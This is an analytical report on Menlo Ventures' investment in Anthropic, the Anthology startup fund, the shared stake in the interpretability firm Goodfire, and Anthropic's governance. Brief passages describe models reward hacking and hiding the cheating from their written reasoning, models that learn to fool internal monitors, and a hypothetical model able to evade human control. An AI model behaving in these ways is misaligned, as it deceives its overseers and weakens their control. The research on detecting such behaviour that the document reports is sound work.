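# Menlo Ventures and Anthropic: the investor's stake, its influence and the lab's safety mission

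## How Menlo built its stake in Anthropic and how it profits from it

Menlo Ventures is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm and one of the larger financial investors in Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude family of AI models. It has invested about $1 billion in Anthropic since 2023. When Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, estimates of the value of Menlo's stake ranged from $20 billion to $25 billion. Menlo also finances the Anthology Fund, a startup fund that Anthropic announced as a $100 million joint initiative. Anthropic says it develops advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and its investors' profits and influence bear on whether it can keep to that purpose.

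H. DuBose Montgomery, an engineer who had recently left Bell Labs, founded Menlo in 1976, according to Menlo Ventures' *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026). The firm later backed Gilead, Siri, Roku and Uber when they were young companies. Menlo Ventures (2025) told a state pension investor in a presentation that it had invested $7.0 billion over its history and paid out $8.8 billion to its own investors. Matt Murphy, a managing partner, led the investment in Anthropic.

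Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, including the siblings Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. It is a public benefit corporation, a kind of for-profit company under Delaware law. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and against a public benefit written into the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. This legal form does not cap profit, and Menlo's return depends on the price of Anthropic's shares, as it would with an ordinary corporation.

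### How a venture firm earns money

A venture firm invests money raised mostly from limited partners, which are institutions such as pension funds, endowments and foundations. It buys shares in young companies and pays out the proceeds when those companies go public or are sold. The firm charges a management fee, commonly around 2% of the fund each year, which covers salaries and rent whether or not the investments do well. It also keeps a share of the profit, often about 20%, called carried interest. Carried interest can be zero or many times the total fees the firm collects.

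A fund normally spreads its money over dozens of companies, which limits how much it can put into any one. Firms get around that limit with a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a pool of money raised to invest in a single company. The Information described how SPVs multiplied as demand for shares in AI startups grew; several firms set them up to buy the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX had owned. An SPV lets a venture firm invest far more in a company than its fund could, and the firm usually earns carried interest on the investment. The limited partners who join take on more risk, because the SPV has no other investments to offset a loss.

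### From the Series C to the listing

Menlo first bought Anthropic shares in the Series C funding round of May 2023, before the company had revenue, according to Menlo Ventures' *Tripling Down on Anthropic* (2025). Another venture firm, Spark Capital, led the round and later had a partner on Anthropic's board, while Menlo was a minor participant. The round raised $450 million and valued Anthropic at $4.5 billion, as reported in VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* (2026), a Reuters report.

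Menlo proposed the next round. Forbes (2024) reported that Anthropic had been telling interested investors it would rather wait until the second half of 2024, but Menlo wanted a bigger stake before growing revenue pushed up the price. The Series D took shape at the end of 2023 and was for $750 million at a valuation of $18.4 billion, about four times that of the Series C. It gave Anthropic cash with little effort while the company was competing to hire people and develop products. The round also settled the terms of investments that Amazon and Google had already promised.

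In *VCs Are Acting Strangely in OpenAI and Anthropic Deals*, Efrati put the price at 75 or more times Anthropic's annualized revenue and wondered why a firm known for backing young startups would pay that much. Shawn Carolan, another managing partner, has since called the deal a "bet-the-firm moment" (quoted in The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet*, 2026). The bet paid off because Anthropic's revenue grew. Annualized revenue reached about $81 billion in October 2026, according to VCCircle, so a $1.5 trillion valuation the following month was only about 19 times revenue, even though the valuation had risen about eighty-fold since the Series D.

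Accounts differ on how Menlo paid. The Next Web splits the $750 million into about $500 million from an SPV and $250 million from Menlo's own fund and firm insiders. Reuters reports that Menlo raised a $750 million SPV from limited partners. The $500 million figure for the SPV has better support, because a notice from the time of the deal, Venture Capital Journal's *Menlo Ventures is raising $500m for Anthropic deal*, gives the same number. Reuters may have mistaken the size of the round for the size of the SPV, or it may have added two SPVs together, since Menlo told the pension investor that there were two for Anthropic. Either way, Menlo had a clear reason to use an SPV, because it had just raised $1.35 billion for all its new investments and a $750 million cheque would have used more than half of that.

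Menlo invested in the $3.5 billion Series E of March 2025, which valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and says it has invested in every round since the Series D. Those rounds include a $13 billion Series F at a $183 billion valuation and two more in February and May 2026, at $380 billion and $965 billion. Menlo has not published what it paid in each round. But if Menlo and its SPV supplied the whole Series D, only about a quarter of its roughly $1 billion went into all the other rounds together, and most of its gain comes from its decision at the end of 2023 to invest in the Series D.

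The $750 million investment bought about 4% of Anthropic at a valuation of $18.4 billion, but Menlo's stake today is under 1.5%. Every later funding round created new shares, as did stock grants to employees, and these diluted any investor who did not keep buying in proportion. Menlo may also have sold some shares, but it has not said whether it did.

### What the stake is worth

Reuters, citing a person familiar with the investment, reported that Menlo had invested over $1 billion in Anthropic for a stake of nearly 1.5%, worth more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. CNBC valued the stake at about $25 billion at the issue price of $83 a share, according to *Anthropic ends its first week worth $1.6tn as VCs count $25bn stakes* (Dina, 2026).

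The share counts explain part of the gap. At $83 a share, $25 billion is about 301 million shares. Anthropic had some 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the listing, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so the stake would be a little over 2% of those. But a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the same price implies about 18 billion shares. This "fully diluted" count includes shares that Anthropic will have to issue if employees exercise their stock options and holders of convertible notes take stock. On that count, 301 million shares is between 1.6% and 1.7%, close to the Reuters figure. If the 1.5% referred to outstanding shares only, the stake would have been worth less than $17 billion at the issue price, and the two reports would be hard to reconcile.

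Rounding could account for much of the remaining difference of a few billion dollars. In June 2026 Bloomberg's sources put the stake at about $14 billion, also close to 1.5% of Anthropic's valuation at the time, which supports the lower end of the range. Menlo invested roughly $1 billion, so the stake was worth about fourteen times its cost on the June estimate and is worth roughly twenty to twenty-five times its cost on the November figures.

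Little of that is cash yet. Existing holders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after a listing in which they may not sell. Lock-ups customarily last 180 days, and The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported that Anthropic was considering a longer one. The company settled on a staged release. MarketWatch found that about 15.5 billion shares, including those still to be issued, were under lock-up or similar agreements. Up to 303 million are released on December 15, 2026, and the same number on January 5, followed by 353 million on each of January 19 and February 2. Together these are only about 8% of the total. Another 1.7 billion are released after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, and more after each earnings report over the next year.

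The published schedule covers all holders together, so Menlo's own dates are unclear. An exception for the first day of trading applied to employees, officers and directors other than the founders. Zinner (2026) calculated in *Anthropic After the IPO* that some existing shareholders also sold a total of about $2 billion in shares in the offering itself. Even if Menlo had been the only seller, which is unlikely, it would have sold no more than about a tenth of its holding. Murphy told CNBC that his firm had delivered more than $1 billion in returns to each of more than five investors. Whatever part of those returns comes from Anthropic is probably still mostly unrealized, and Menlo will have reason to care about Anthropic's share price well into 2027.

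### What Menlo earns from it

The stake has already helped Menlo raise more money. In June 2026 the firm announced its largest raise, $3 billion for two funds. Menlo Ventures XVII invests in companies at their earliest stages, and Menlo Inflection IV invests from the Series B onwards. Menlo's previous raise, in November 2023, was $1.35 billion, according to *Menlo Ventures Raises $3 Billion for AI* (2026) by Cooley, Menlo's law firm.

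Menlo had planned to raise much less. Minutes of the Washington State Investment Board (2025), which invests public pension money, record a target of $650 million for the first fund, and InforCapital's *Menlo Inflection IV* lists a target of about $800 million for the second. Menlo raised roughly double the two targets combined. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion to $965 billion between the September 2025 pitch and the June 2026 announcement.

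Menlo Ventures relied on its Anthropic stake in its pitch to the Washington board. It said that a major position in a developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, was one of three parts of its AI strategy. It also showed the board that $80 million put into the two Anthropic SPVs was worth $128 million by the middle of 2025. The board then committed $175 million to one new fund and $225 million to the other, according to Connect Money's *Washington State Investment Board Commits $1.6B Across Private Markets*. Anthropic may not explain the whole increase, though, because limited partners were investing heavily in AI generally. Kleiner Perkins raised $3.5 billion for AI funds in March 2026, and Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $15 billion early that year.

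The following illustrative example uses the stake reported by Reuters, a round $1 billion for its cost, and the customary 20% carried interest and 2% management fee. Menlo's actual terms may differ.

| Item | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|
| 1.5% of Anthropic at $1.5 trillion | $22.5 billion |
| Gain after the $1 billion cost | $21.5 billion |
| Carried interest at 20% of the gain | $4.3 billion |
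| Carried interest lost if Anthropic's price falls 10% | $0.45 billion |
| Yearly 2% fee on the new $3 billion | $60 million |

On these numbers, the carried interest from Anthropic equals about seventy years of fees on the largest funds Menlo has ever raised. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the firm the equivalent of seven and a half years of those fees. The shares have already had falls nearly that large, including one of 8.5% on November 20. The limited partners depend on Anthropic almost as heavily. In the example, they get back about $18 billion, twice what Menlo had paid out to all its investors between 1977 and the middle of 2025.

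Menlo would survive a collapse in Anthropic's shares, because investors have already committed money to its new funds and $60 million a year is enough to run a firm of its size. But the partners would lose most of their paper fortune and the track record on which they raised the new money.

The estimate is imprecise partly because Menlo has not disclosed the fee or carried interest on its Anthropic SPVs. Large limited partners often negotiate lower rates on such vehicles than on ordinary funds. If half of the gain sat in SPVs that paid 10% instead of 20%, the firm's share would drop from $4.3 billion to about $3.2 billion. The split between funds and SPVs also matters because losses on other companies usually reduce the carried interest in an ordinary fund, while an SPV that holds only Anthropic has no such losses. Menlo also has not said how much of the $250 million from its fund and its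 insiders was the insiders' own money, on which they would normally owe no carried interest and keep the whole gain.

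## The startup fund and the Goodfire investment that Menlo and Anthropic share

In July 2024 Menlo and Anthropic launched the Anthology Fund for young AI startups. In April 2025 both bought shares in Goodfire, one of the fund's first companies, which studies how AI models work internally.

### How the Anthology Fund works

Menlo supplies all of the $100 million. TechCrunch's *Menlo Ventures and Anthropic team up on a $100M AI fund* (2024) reports that Menlo's press office said at the launch that the firm was still discussing the exact source of the money with its limited partners. Anthology may therefore be a label for part of Menlo's ordinary funds rather than a separate fund with its own investors.

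Founders apply through an online form. Menlo scores and ranks the applications with its own machine-learning software and vets them less than it would a normal investment. In *Powering AI Innovation*, Menlo promises to reply within two weeks. Strong applicants then meet the firm's investors, who decide whether to invest. Investments start at $100,000 and go to companies from the pre-seed stage, when there may be little more than an idea, to Series A. Menlo can lead a round or join one led by another firm, and it hopes to invest again in the companies that do best.

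Anthropic contributes credits for its models, initially $25,000 per startup. According to CryptoRank, Menlo partner Tim Tully estimated that these would last four to six months. By August 2025 founders got $30,000 in Anthropic credits and $100,000 for Amazon's cloud, according to Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025). They also get technical advice from Anthropic's staff, quarterly sessions, and demo days twice a year with Anthropic leaders such as Daniela Amodei. Murphy told CNBC that founders would have a direct line, or "bat phone," to the company.

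Founders do not have to build on Claude, though Menlo assumed at the launch that the best developers would want to. Menlo does look for "some key alignment with Anthropic", according to the 2025 update.

Anthropic has no financial interest in the fund. It puts no money into the startups through Anthology and takes no shares in them, so it earns nothing when one is sold. It is less clear how much say Anthropic has in choosing them. The fund's investment team consists of Menlo partners, and there is no sign that Anthropic can vote on an investment or veto one. But Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) says that Menlo and Anthropic "co-lead" the fund, and the August 2025 update lists "companies with strategic benefit to Anthropic" as one kind of investment the fund makes. Menlo would have reason to favour such companies even if Anthropic never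 asked, because a 0.5% rise in Anthropic's share price adds about as much to the value of Menlo's stake as the whole fund contains.

### What each side gains

Murphy modelled Anthology on the iFund, which his former firm Kleiner Perkins set up with Apple in 2008 to back developers of iPhone apps. He told CNBC that the iFund gave Apple "a lens into a whole set of early developers" and gave the developers a view of what Apple was planning to sell. Daniela Amodei similarly wanted Anthropic to use what it learns from startups to improve its products. Anthropic also gains customers early, and a startup that grows may spend far more on Claude than its credits were worth.

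Menlo sees many startups and can offer founders direct access to Anthropic, which most rival firms cannot. Menlo said in its anniversary announcement that the fund gives it a "real-time window" into talent and the infrastructure that new companies need. The fund also keeps Menlo's partners in regular contact with Anthropic's leaders, but it gives them little leverage because the fund's $100 million is less than Anthropic takes in during half a day at its October 2026 revenue rate.

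### What the fund has backed

Menlo picked 18 companies from thousands of applications for the first group, which it announced in December 2024. The total had passed 30 by August 2025 and 60 by June 2026. By then Menlo counted three exits (sales that let an investor cash out). Microsoft had bought Fintool, which makes software for financial analysis, Cursor had bought Graphite, which makes tools for programmers, and Cisco had announced it would buy the security company Astrix. Menlo has not said what it earned from any of them. The headline "Stripe Takes OpenRouter" in The Information's *The Briefing* suggests there may be a fourth.

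If Menlo has invested the full $100 million, it has put less than $1.7 million into each company on average. Menlo describes the investments it leads as commitments of seven to ten years, so three exits in two years are too few to judge the fund's returns.

Anthropic said the fund would invest in five areas, including "trust and safety tooling". Menlo's definition of that area covers tools that make AI safer and are also "scalable, profitable solutions". Menlo Ventures' *Unveiling the First Cohort of Anthology Fund-Backed AI Startups* (2024) names ten companies and describes eight others without naming them, and the two later updates bring the named total to 17. Few of the companies fit Menlo's definition, and only Goodfire builds tools for examining AI models. Astrix would count under a looser definition, since it secures the accounts and keys that software, including AI agents, uses to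 log in to other systems. Most of the rest sell applications such as tax software, medical chart review and a nutrition app.

Two of the 17 named companies, Mercor and Turing, supply AI labs with people or data for training models, so more of the 17 help build models than help inspect them. This count leaves out more than 40 companies, some of which may work on safety. On the available evidence, though, Anthology is mainly a commercial fund that made one notable safety investment.

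### When Anthropic competes with startups that Menlo backs

Anthropic sells applications as well as models, so it can compete with its own customers. All Hands, in Anthology's first group, makes an open-source platform for AI agents that write software. Anthropic sells Claude Code, which does much the same job.

The conflict was most visible in legal software. In early 2026 Anthropic released a plugin that reviews contracts for companies' in-house lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) described it as a warning to any vendor whose product is little more than a wrapper around someone else's model. In May Anthropic announced a larger set of legal tools, including 12 plugins for tasks such as checking a merger or drafting an employment handbook. The announcement also mentioned the legal AI products Legora and Eve, according to Fortune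 (2026). Menlo has invested in both, though it does not describe either as an Anthology company.

Harry Stebbings, who hosts the venture capital podcast 20VC, raised the question with Murphy in July 2026. The show notes to 20VC's *Leading Anthropic's First Ever Round* (2026) summarise Murphy's answer as "Why Anthropic Is Not a Threat to Legora" but don't give his reasons. A few days earlier, he had made a similar case for Lovable, another Menlo company, which lets people without technical skills build software. According to Recall's *Menlo Ventures’ Matt Murphy on why Anthropic is winning* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch podcast, he said that Lovable and Claude Code overlap only slightly and that the market has room for both. Legora's own defence, which a spokesperson gave in City AM's *Anthropic’s new tool raises bar for legal AI startups*, is that a plugin "is not a full legal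 AI platform".

Murphy may be right, but he is well protected if he is wrong. If Anthropic takes customers from Legora, Menlo loses on its Legora investment but gains on its much larger one in Anthropic, a hedge that Legora's founders don't have.

Founders backed by Anthology also tell a possible competitor what they are building when they ask Anthropic's engineers for help or show their products at a demo day. The fund's published terms set no limits on what Menlo may tell Anthropic about the startups it backs or the thousands it turns down. There is no known case of Anthropic using a startup's plans against it, and founders learn something about Anthropic's plans in return. Still, Murphy and Daniela Amodei both presented the flow of information to Anthropic as a purpose of the fund, so founders should expect it.

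### What Goodfire does

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. Its founders are Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, who had worked together at a recruiting startup, and Tom McGrath, who had started the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, previously worked on interpretability at OpenAI with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic.

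A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces the next word. Engineers can read every number but usually cannot tell what each one means. Researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. They then look for the texts that make a feature active, which suggests what it represents. They also turn the feature up or down to see how the model's answers change. Goodfire's first platform, Ember, gave customers this kind of access to a model's internals.

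Some of Goodfire's later work is closer to monitoring models for misbehavior. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Leon Bergen and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating at a task. They found a signal in the model's activations that accompanies the cheating, and built probes, small programs that read activations, to detect it in real time. Such probes could catch cheating that a model leaves out of its written reasoning.

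Goodfire also uses what it finds to train models. It reports in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it halved the rate at which one language model made things up. Such training could backfire if a model learns to satisfy the internal monitor without changing its behaviour. Goodfire sells its methods to scientists too, and used them to find a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease in another company's biological model.

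Researchers disagree about how much interpretability can achieve. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in even the largest models are now understandable. His main example is a well-known neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. Many researchers had taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together, but Cammarata says it detects a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work. If Hilton is right, no one, including Goodfire, can yet certify a model as safe by looking inside it.

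### Who has paid for Goodfire

| Round | Amount | Menlo | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, 2024 | $7 million | Invested through Anthology | Did not invest |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Led the round | Invested an undisclosed amount |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | Invested | Not named as an investor |

The Series A was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Deedy Das, the Menlo partner responsible for the deal, joined Goodfire's board. Neither Menlo's post nor Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* states how much Anthropic invested. A lead investor usually puts in the most, and at least five other firms took part, so Anthropic almost certainly invested well under $25 million.

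Dario Amodei gave safety as his reason. He called mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer how a network computes its answers, "among the best bets" for making AI models understandable and steerable. Das made a more commercial argument. He thought AI models would be everywhere and people would not accept being governed by systems nobody understands. He therefore expected businesses to pay for tools to understand and control them.

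B Capital led the February Series B, which valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. OpenAI later considered buying the company for at least $5 billion, four times that valuation. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches.

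### Whether Goodfire is independent

The case for the investment is that it paid for safety research that might otherwise have lacked money. This is most plausible for the first two rounds, when Goodfire was less than a year old and had little to sell. It is less plausible for 2026, when Goodfire raised three times as much from a group led by another firm and including Salesforce's venture arm and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Even in 2025 several other investors wanted to invest, so Goodfire might have raised the $50 million without Anthropic, and Amodei's endorsement may have been worth more to it than Anthropic's money.

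The shared investment can also be seen less favourably, because an AI lab and one of its main investors now own part of a company whose tools could expose faults in the lab's models. Menlo's incentives are more worrying than Anthropic's. If a Goodfire finding cut the value of Anthropic's shares by 10%, Menlo's stake would lose about $2 billion, more than all of Goodfire was worth in February 2026. As a Goodfire director, Das has a legal duty to act in that company's interest, but his firm, Menlo, would be much better off if Goodfire never published such a finding.

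No public evidence shows that either investor has influenced what Goodfire studies or publishes. Cammarata's Goodfire essay rejects superposition, an idea Anthropic's researchers did much to develop and the usual explanation for neurons that seem to do several jobs. This is only weak evidence of Goodfire's independence, because a dispute about theory does not threaten Anthropic's sales.

Goodfire's work for OpenAI is a more practical test. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside groups to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*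 (2026) but considered all four groups good choices.

Goodfire has two opposing conflicts of interest in that job. Anthropic, one of its shareholders, competes with OpenAI and could benefit from a harsh report. But OpenAI has considered buying Goodfire at a price that would enrich all its shareholders, which gives Goodfire a reason to be lenient. OpenAI's rules for the assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. An acquisition by OpenAI would damage Goodfire's independence far more than Anthropic's minority stake has.

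Anthropic's control over access to Claude probably matters more than its shares in Goodfire. Interpretability researchers need a model's activations, and Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so it could keep Goodfire from studying Claude's internals even if it owned no part of the company. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. If it picked Goodfire, the company would be examining the models of one of its shareholders. Anthropic and Goodfire would then need to disclose the investment and keep Menlo's director away from the findings until publication.

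## Who controls Anthropic: investors, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders

Menlo is a large shareholder in Anthropic but has almost no formal control over it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders, elects most of the directors, and the seven co-founders control the election of the rest. Since the November 2026 listing, the founders have also held a majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

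### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust does

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who choose and supervise the chief executive. Directors who want to keep their seats therefore have good reason to look after the share price. Public benefit status lets directors weigh other interests, but it gives no one except shareholders the power to replace them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that AI could greatly harm or help people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain with it. It wanted a majority of directors to answer to a body that would take those people into account.

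The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a single Class T share, which has no economic value but lets them elect and remove directors.

The trust first elected one of five directors, with a second seat due to follow, according to a discussion of the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven, though Zinner notes that one of those four seats requires additional approval. This could matter because the trust needs all four seats for a majority.

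Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain major actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong writer. The notice gives trustees time to act through their directors but doesn't give them a veto.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation. Only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, remains from that group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists three others:

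- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October.

The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Investors have no vote in the choice. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

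### The board before the listing

Before the listing, common shareholders elected two of the seven directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that venture firms usually buy, elected a third, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. Anthropic had created the seat at the Series C for investors in that round and later ones, so Menlo probably had a vote on who filled it.

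The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops found it still empty in October. The trust had the right to a board majority at that point but was not using it. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tied board vote, so he would have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had voted against the other three.

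The investors' director once had more power than a single vote. Under an earlier charter, certain decisions, listed in a private agreement, needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. The September 2026 charter no longer included this rule. It still included a protection against dilution, which applied if Anthropic issued certain kinds of stock without the director's approval. A separate investors' rights agreement, also private, may have added other rights.

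### What changed when Anthropic went public

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve voting control for the founders, as reported in The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. No public record shows how Menlo voted. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the five resulting classes of stock.

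| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
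| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

The general vote now elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so investors no longer have their own seat to fill. The single Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares combined, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders' votes would not usually change a result. The founders, who have each pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity, can also keep control while giving away most of their wealth.

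The founders' control has two limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split the same way as the Class A votes. The share also disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would keep electing most of the board after the founders had gone.

### Menlo's place on the board and its share of the vote

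Menlo has no director at Anthropic. Menlo's Matt Murphy reportedly became a board observer after the Series D, which let him attend meetings without voting, but he no longer holds that position. Observers can learn about a company's plans early and argue with its directors, so Menlo lost that access when it lost the role.

Anthropic has not published Menlo's voting power, but it can be estimated. Zinner reports that after the offering Amazon held 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google held 13.4%, all of it in non-voting Class N shares. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund. In a private sale alongside the IPO, seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought about $26 billion of Class N shares. Google bought about $10 billion of that, which its 13.4% already includes.

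| Step | Shares |
|---|---|
| Outstanding after the listing | 13.4 billion |
| Less Amazon and Google | 3.75 billion |
| Less the Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion |
| Less other buyers in the private sale, at $83 a share | 0.19 billion |
| Class A shares remaining | about 8.6 billion |
| Menlo's shares, from the $20 billion and $25 billion estimates | 0.24 to 0.30 billion |

On these figures, Menlo holds 2.8% to 3.5% of the Class A shares. That class has 49.9% of the general vote, so Menlo has 1.4% to 1.7% of that vote.

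The estimate assumes that Menlo holds only Class A stock, which is likely because it is a financial investor, not a supplier or strategic partner. It also assumes that Menlo votes the shares in its SPVs, as SPV managers usually do. Some strategic partners may hold Class N shares from earlier rounds that the table leaves out, which would make Menlo's percentage slightly higher. If the Public Benefit Fund's shares are not part of the 13.4 billion, the percentage would be slightly lower.

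Outside investors' shares would not change the result of a vote that the founders agree on. *Menlo-Anteil an Anthropic ist laut Reuters 20 Mrd. Dollar wert* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that Lightspeed, another venture firm, owns more than 2% of Anthropic. Menlo and Lightspeed together would have only about 4% of the general vote. Public investors paid $93.5 billion for the 1.127 billion shares whose sale Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20, but those shares carry only about 6.5% of the vote. The founders already control 50.1%, and their Class A shares, about 240 million each, add nearly 10 percentage points.

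If the founders were deadlocked or the Class F share had expired, Menlo's roughly 3% of the Class A shares would give it about 3% of the general vote, more than it has otherwise. That could matter in a close election, but only for three of the seven board seats.

### How founders and shareholders could dissolve the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a database page checked by an AI model, puts it at 75% of voting power until November 2025, excluding the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. The page also mentions a second route, which used majorities of the founders' shares and the preferred stock. The 75% threshold reportedly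 rose to 85% later, which would fit Anthropic's plan.

The charter contained no such override in September 2026. loops found that converting the Class T share into ordinary stock needed the trust's consent, and concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not then public. Menlo could not have used an 85% rule alone or blocked others from using it. The founders probably could have blocked it, since they own about a fifth of the Class A shares even after the listing diluted them.

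Dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one founder can therefore block it, however many shares investors buy.

How much protection the shareholder vote adds depends on which shares count. If the Class F share counts, its 50.1% lets the seven founders decide the vote alone, provided they agree. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders could act against the trustees together with employees, which suggests that the founders' votes are not enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reached the same conclusion after reading the prospectus (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The reason is probably the employees' Class E shares, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control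 Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as carrying votes on "specified protections". Those protections probably include the trust, but this is an inference, because the prospectus cover does not list the matters on which Class E holders vote.

Employees' votes would matter even if only Class A shares counted. NPR puts their combined equity at $232 billion, or about 2.8 billion shares at the issue price. Some of that is probably unexercised options. If all of it were Class A stock, though, founders and employees would own roughly half the class, and outside investors could decide the result. This is the only plausible vote in which Menlo's 3% of Class A might help weaken the trust, and it could happen only if all seven founders had already decided to weaken it.

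### Who could order or reverse a safety delay

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready to sell, tests suggest it might evade human control, and a three-month delay for more testing would cut the share price by 10%. The delay would cost Menlo more than $2 billion on paper.

Dario Amodei and his managers could order the delay themselves, without asking shareholders. It is less clear whether the decision must go to the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law, who said he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for that in the prospectus. But the board supervises the chief executive and could overrule or replace him by majority vote.

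If management wanted to release the model and the trust's four directors wanted to wait, the directors could impose a delay if all four seats were filled and they voted together. The trustees could not order the delay themselves, but they could replace a director who refused to support it. That would take time, and a release might take only days. The founders could elect three directors who favoured the release, but the trust's four would outvote them. To release the model, the founders would have to persuade the trust's directors or dissolve the trust.

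The founders might instead want to wait while Menlo wants the revenue. Menlo could vote against the founders' candidates for the board, but they would win anyway. It could complain, or sell shares as its lock-up expired. It could also sue, because Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation challenge how directors have balanced their duties. But those duties include considering the public benefit, so the directors could easily defend a three-month delay for safety tests.

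Menlo therefore cannot use its votes to end a delay that the founders support. Its votes could help only if the founders wanted to overcome the trust.

### Whether the trust can restrain anyone

Early critics worried mainly about investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. One participant in the discussion argued that Google and Amazon must have more power than the trust, or they would not have invested. Another replied that investors sometimes accept a real chance of losing everything if the expected return is high enough. The share classes support this reply, since Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no general vote.

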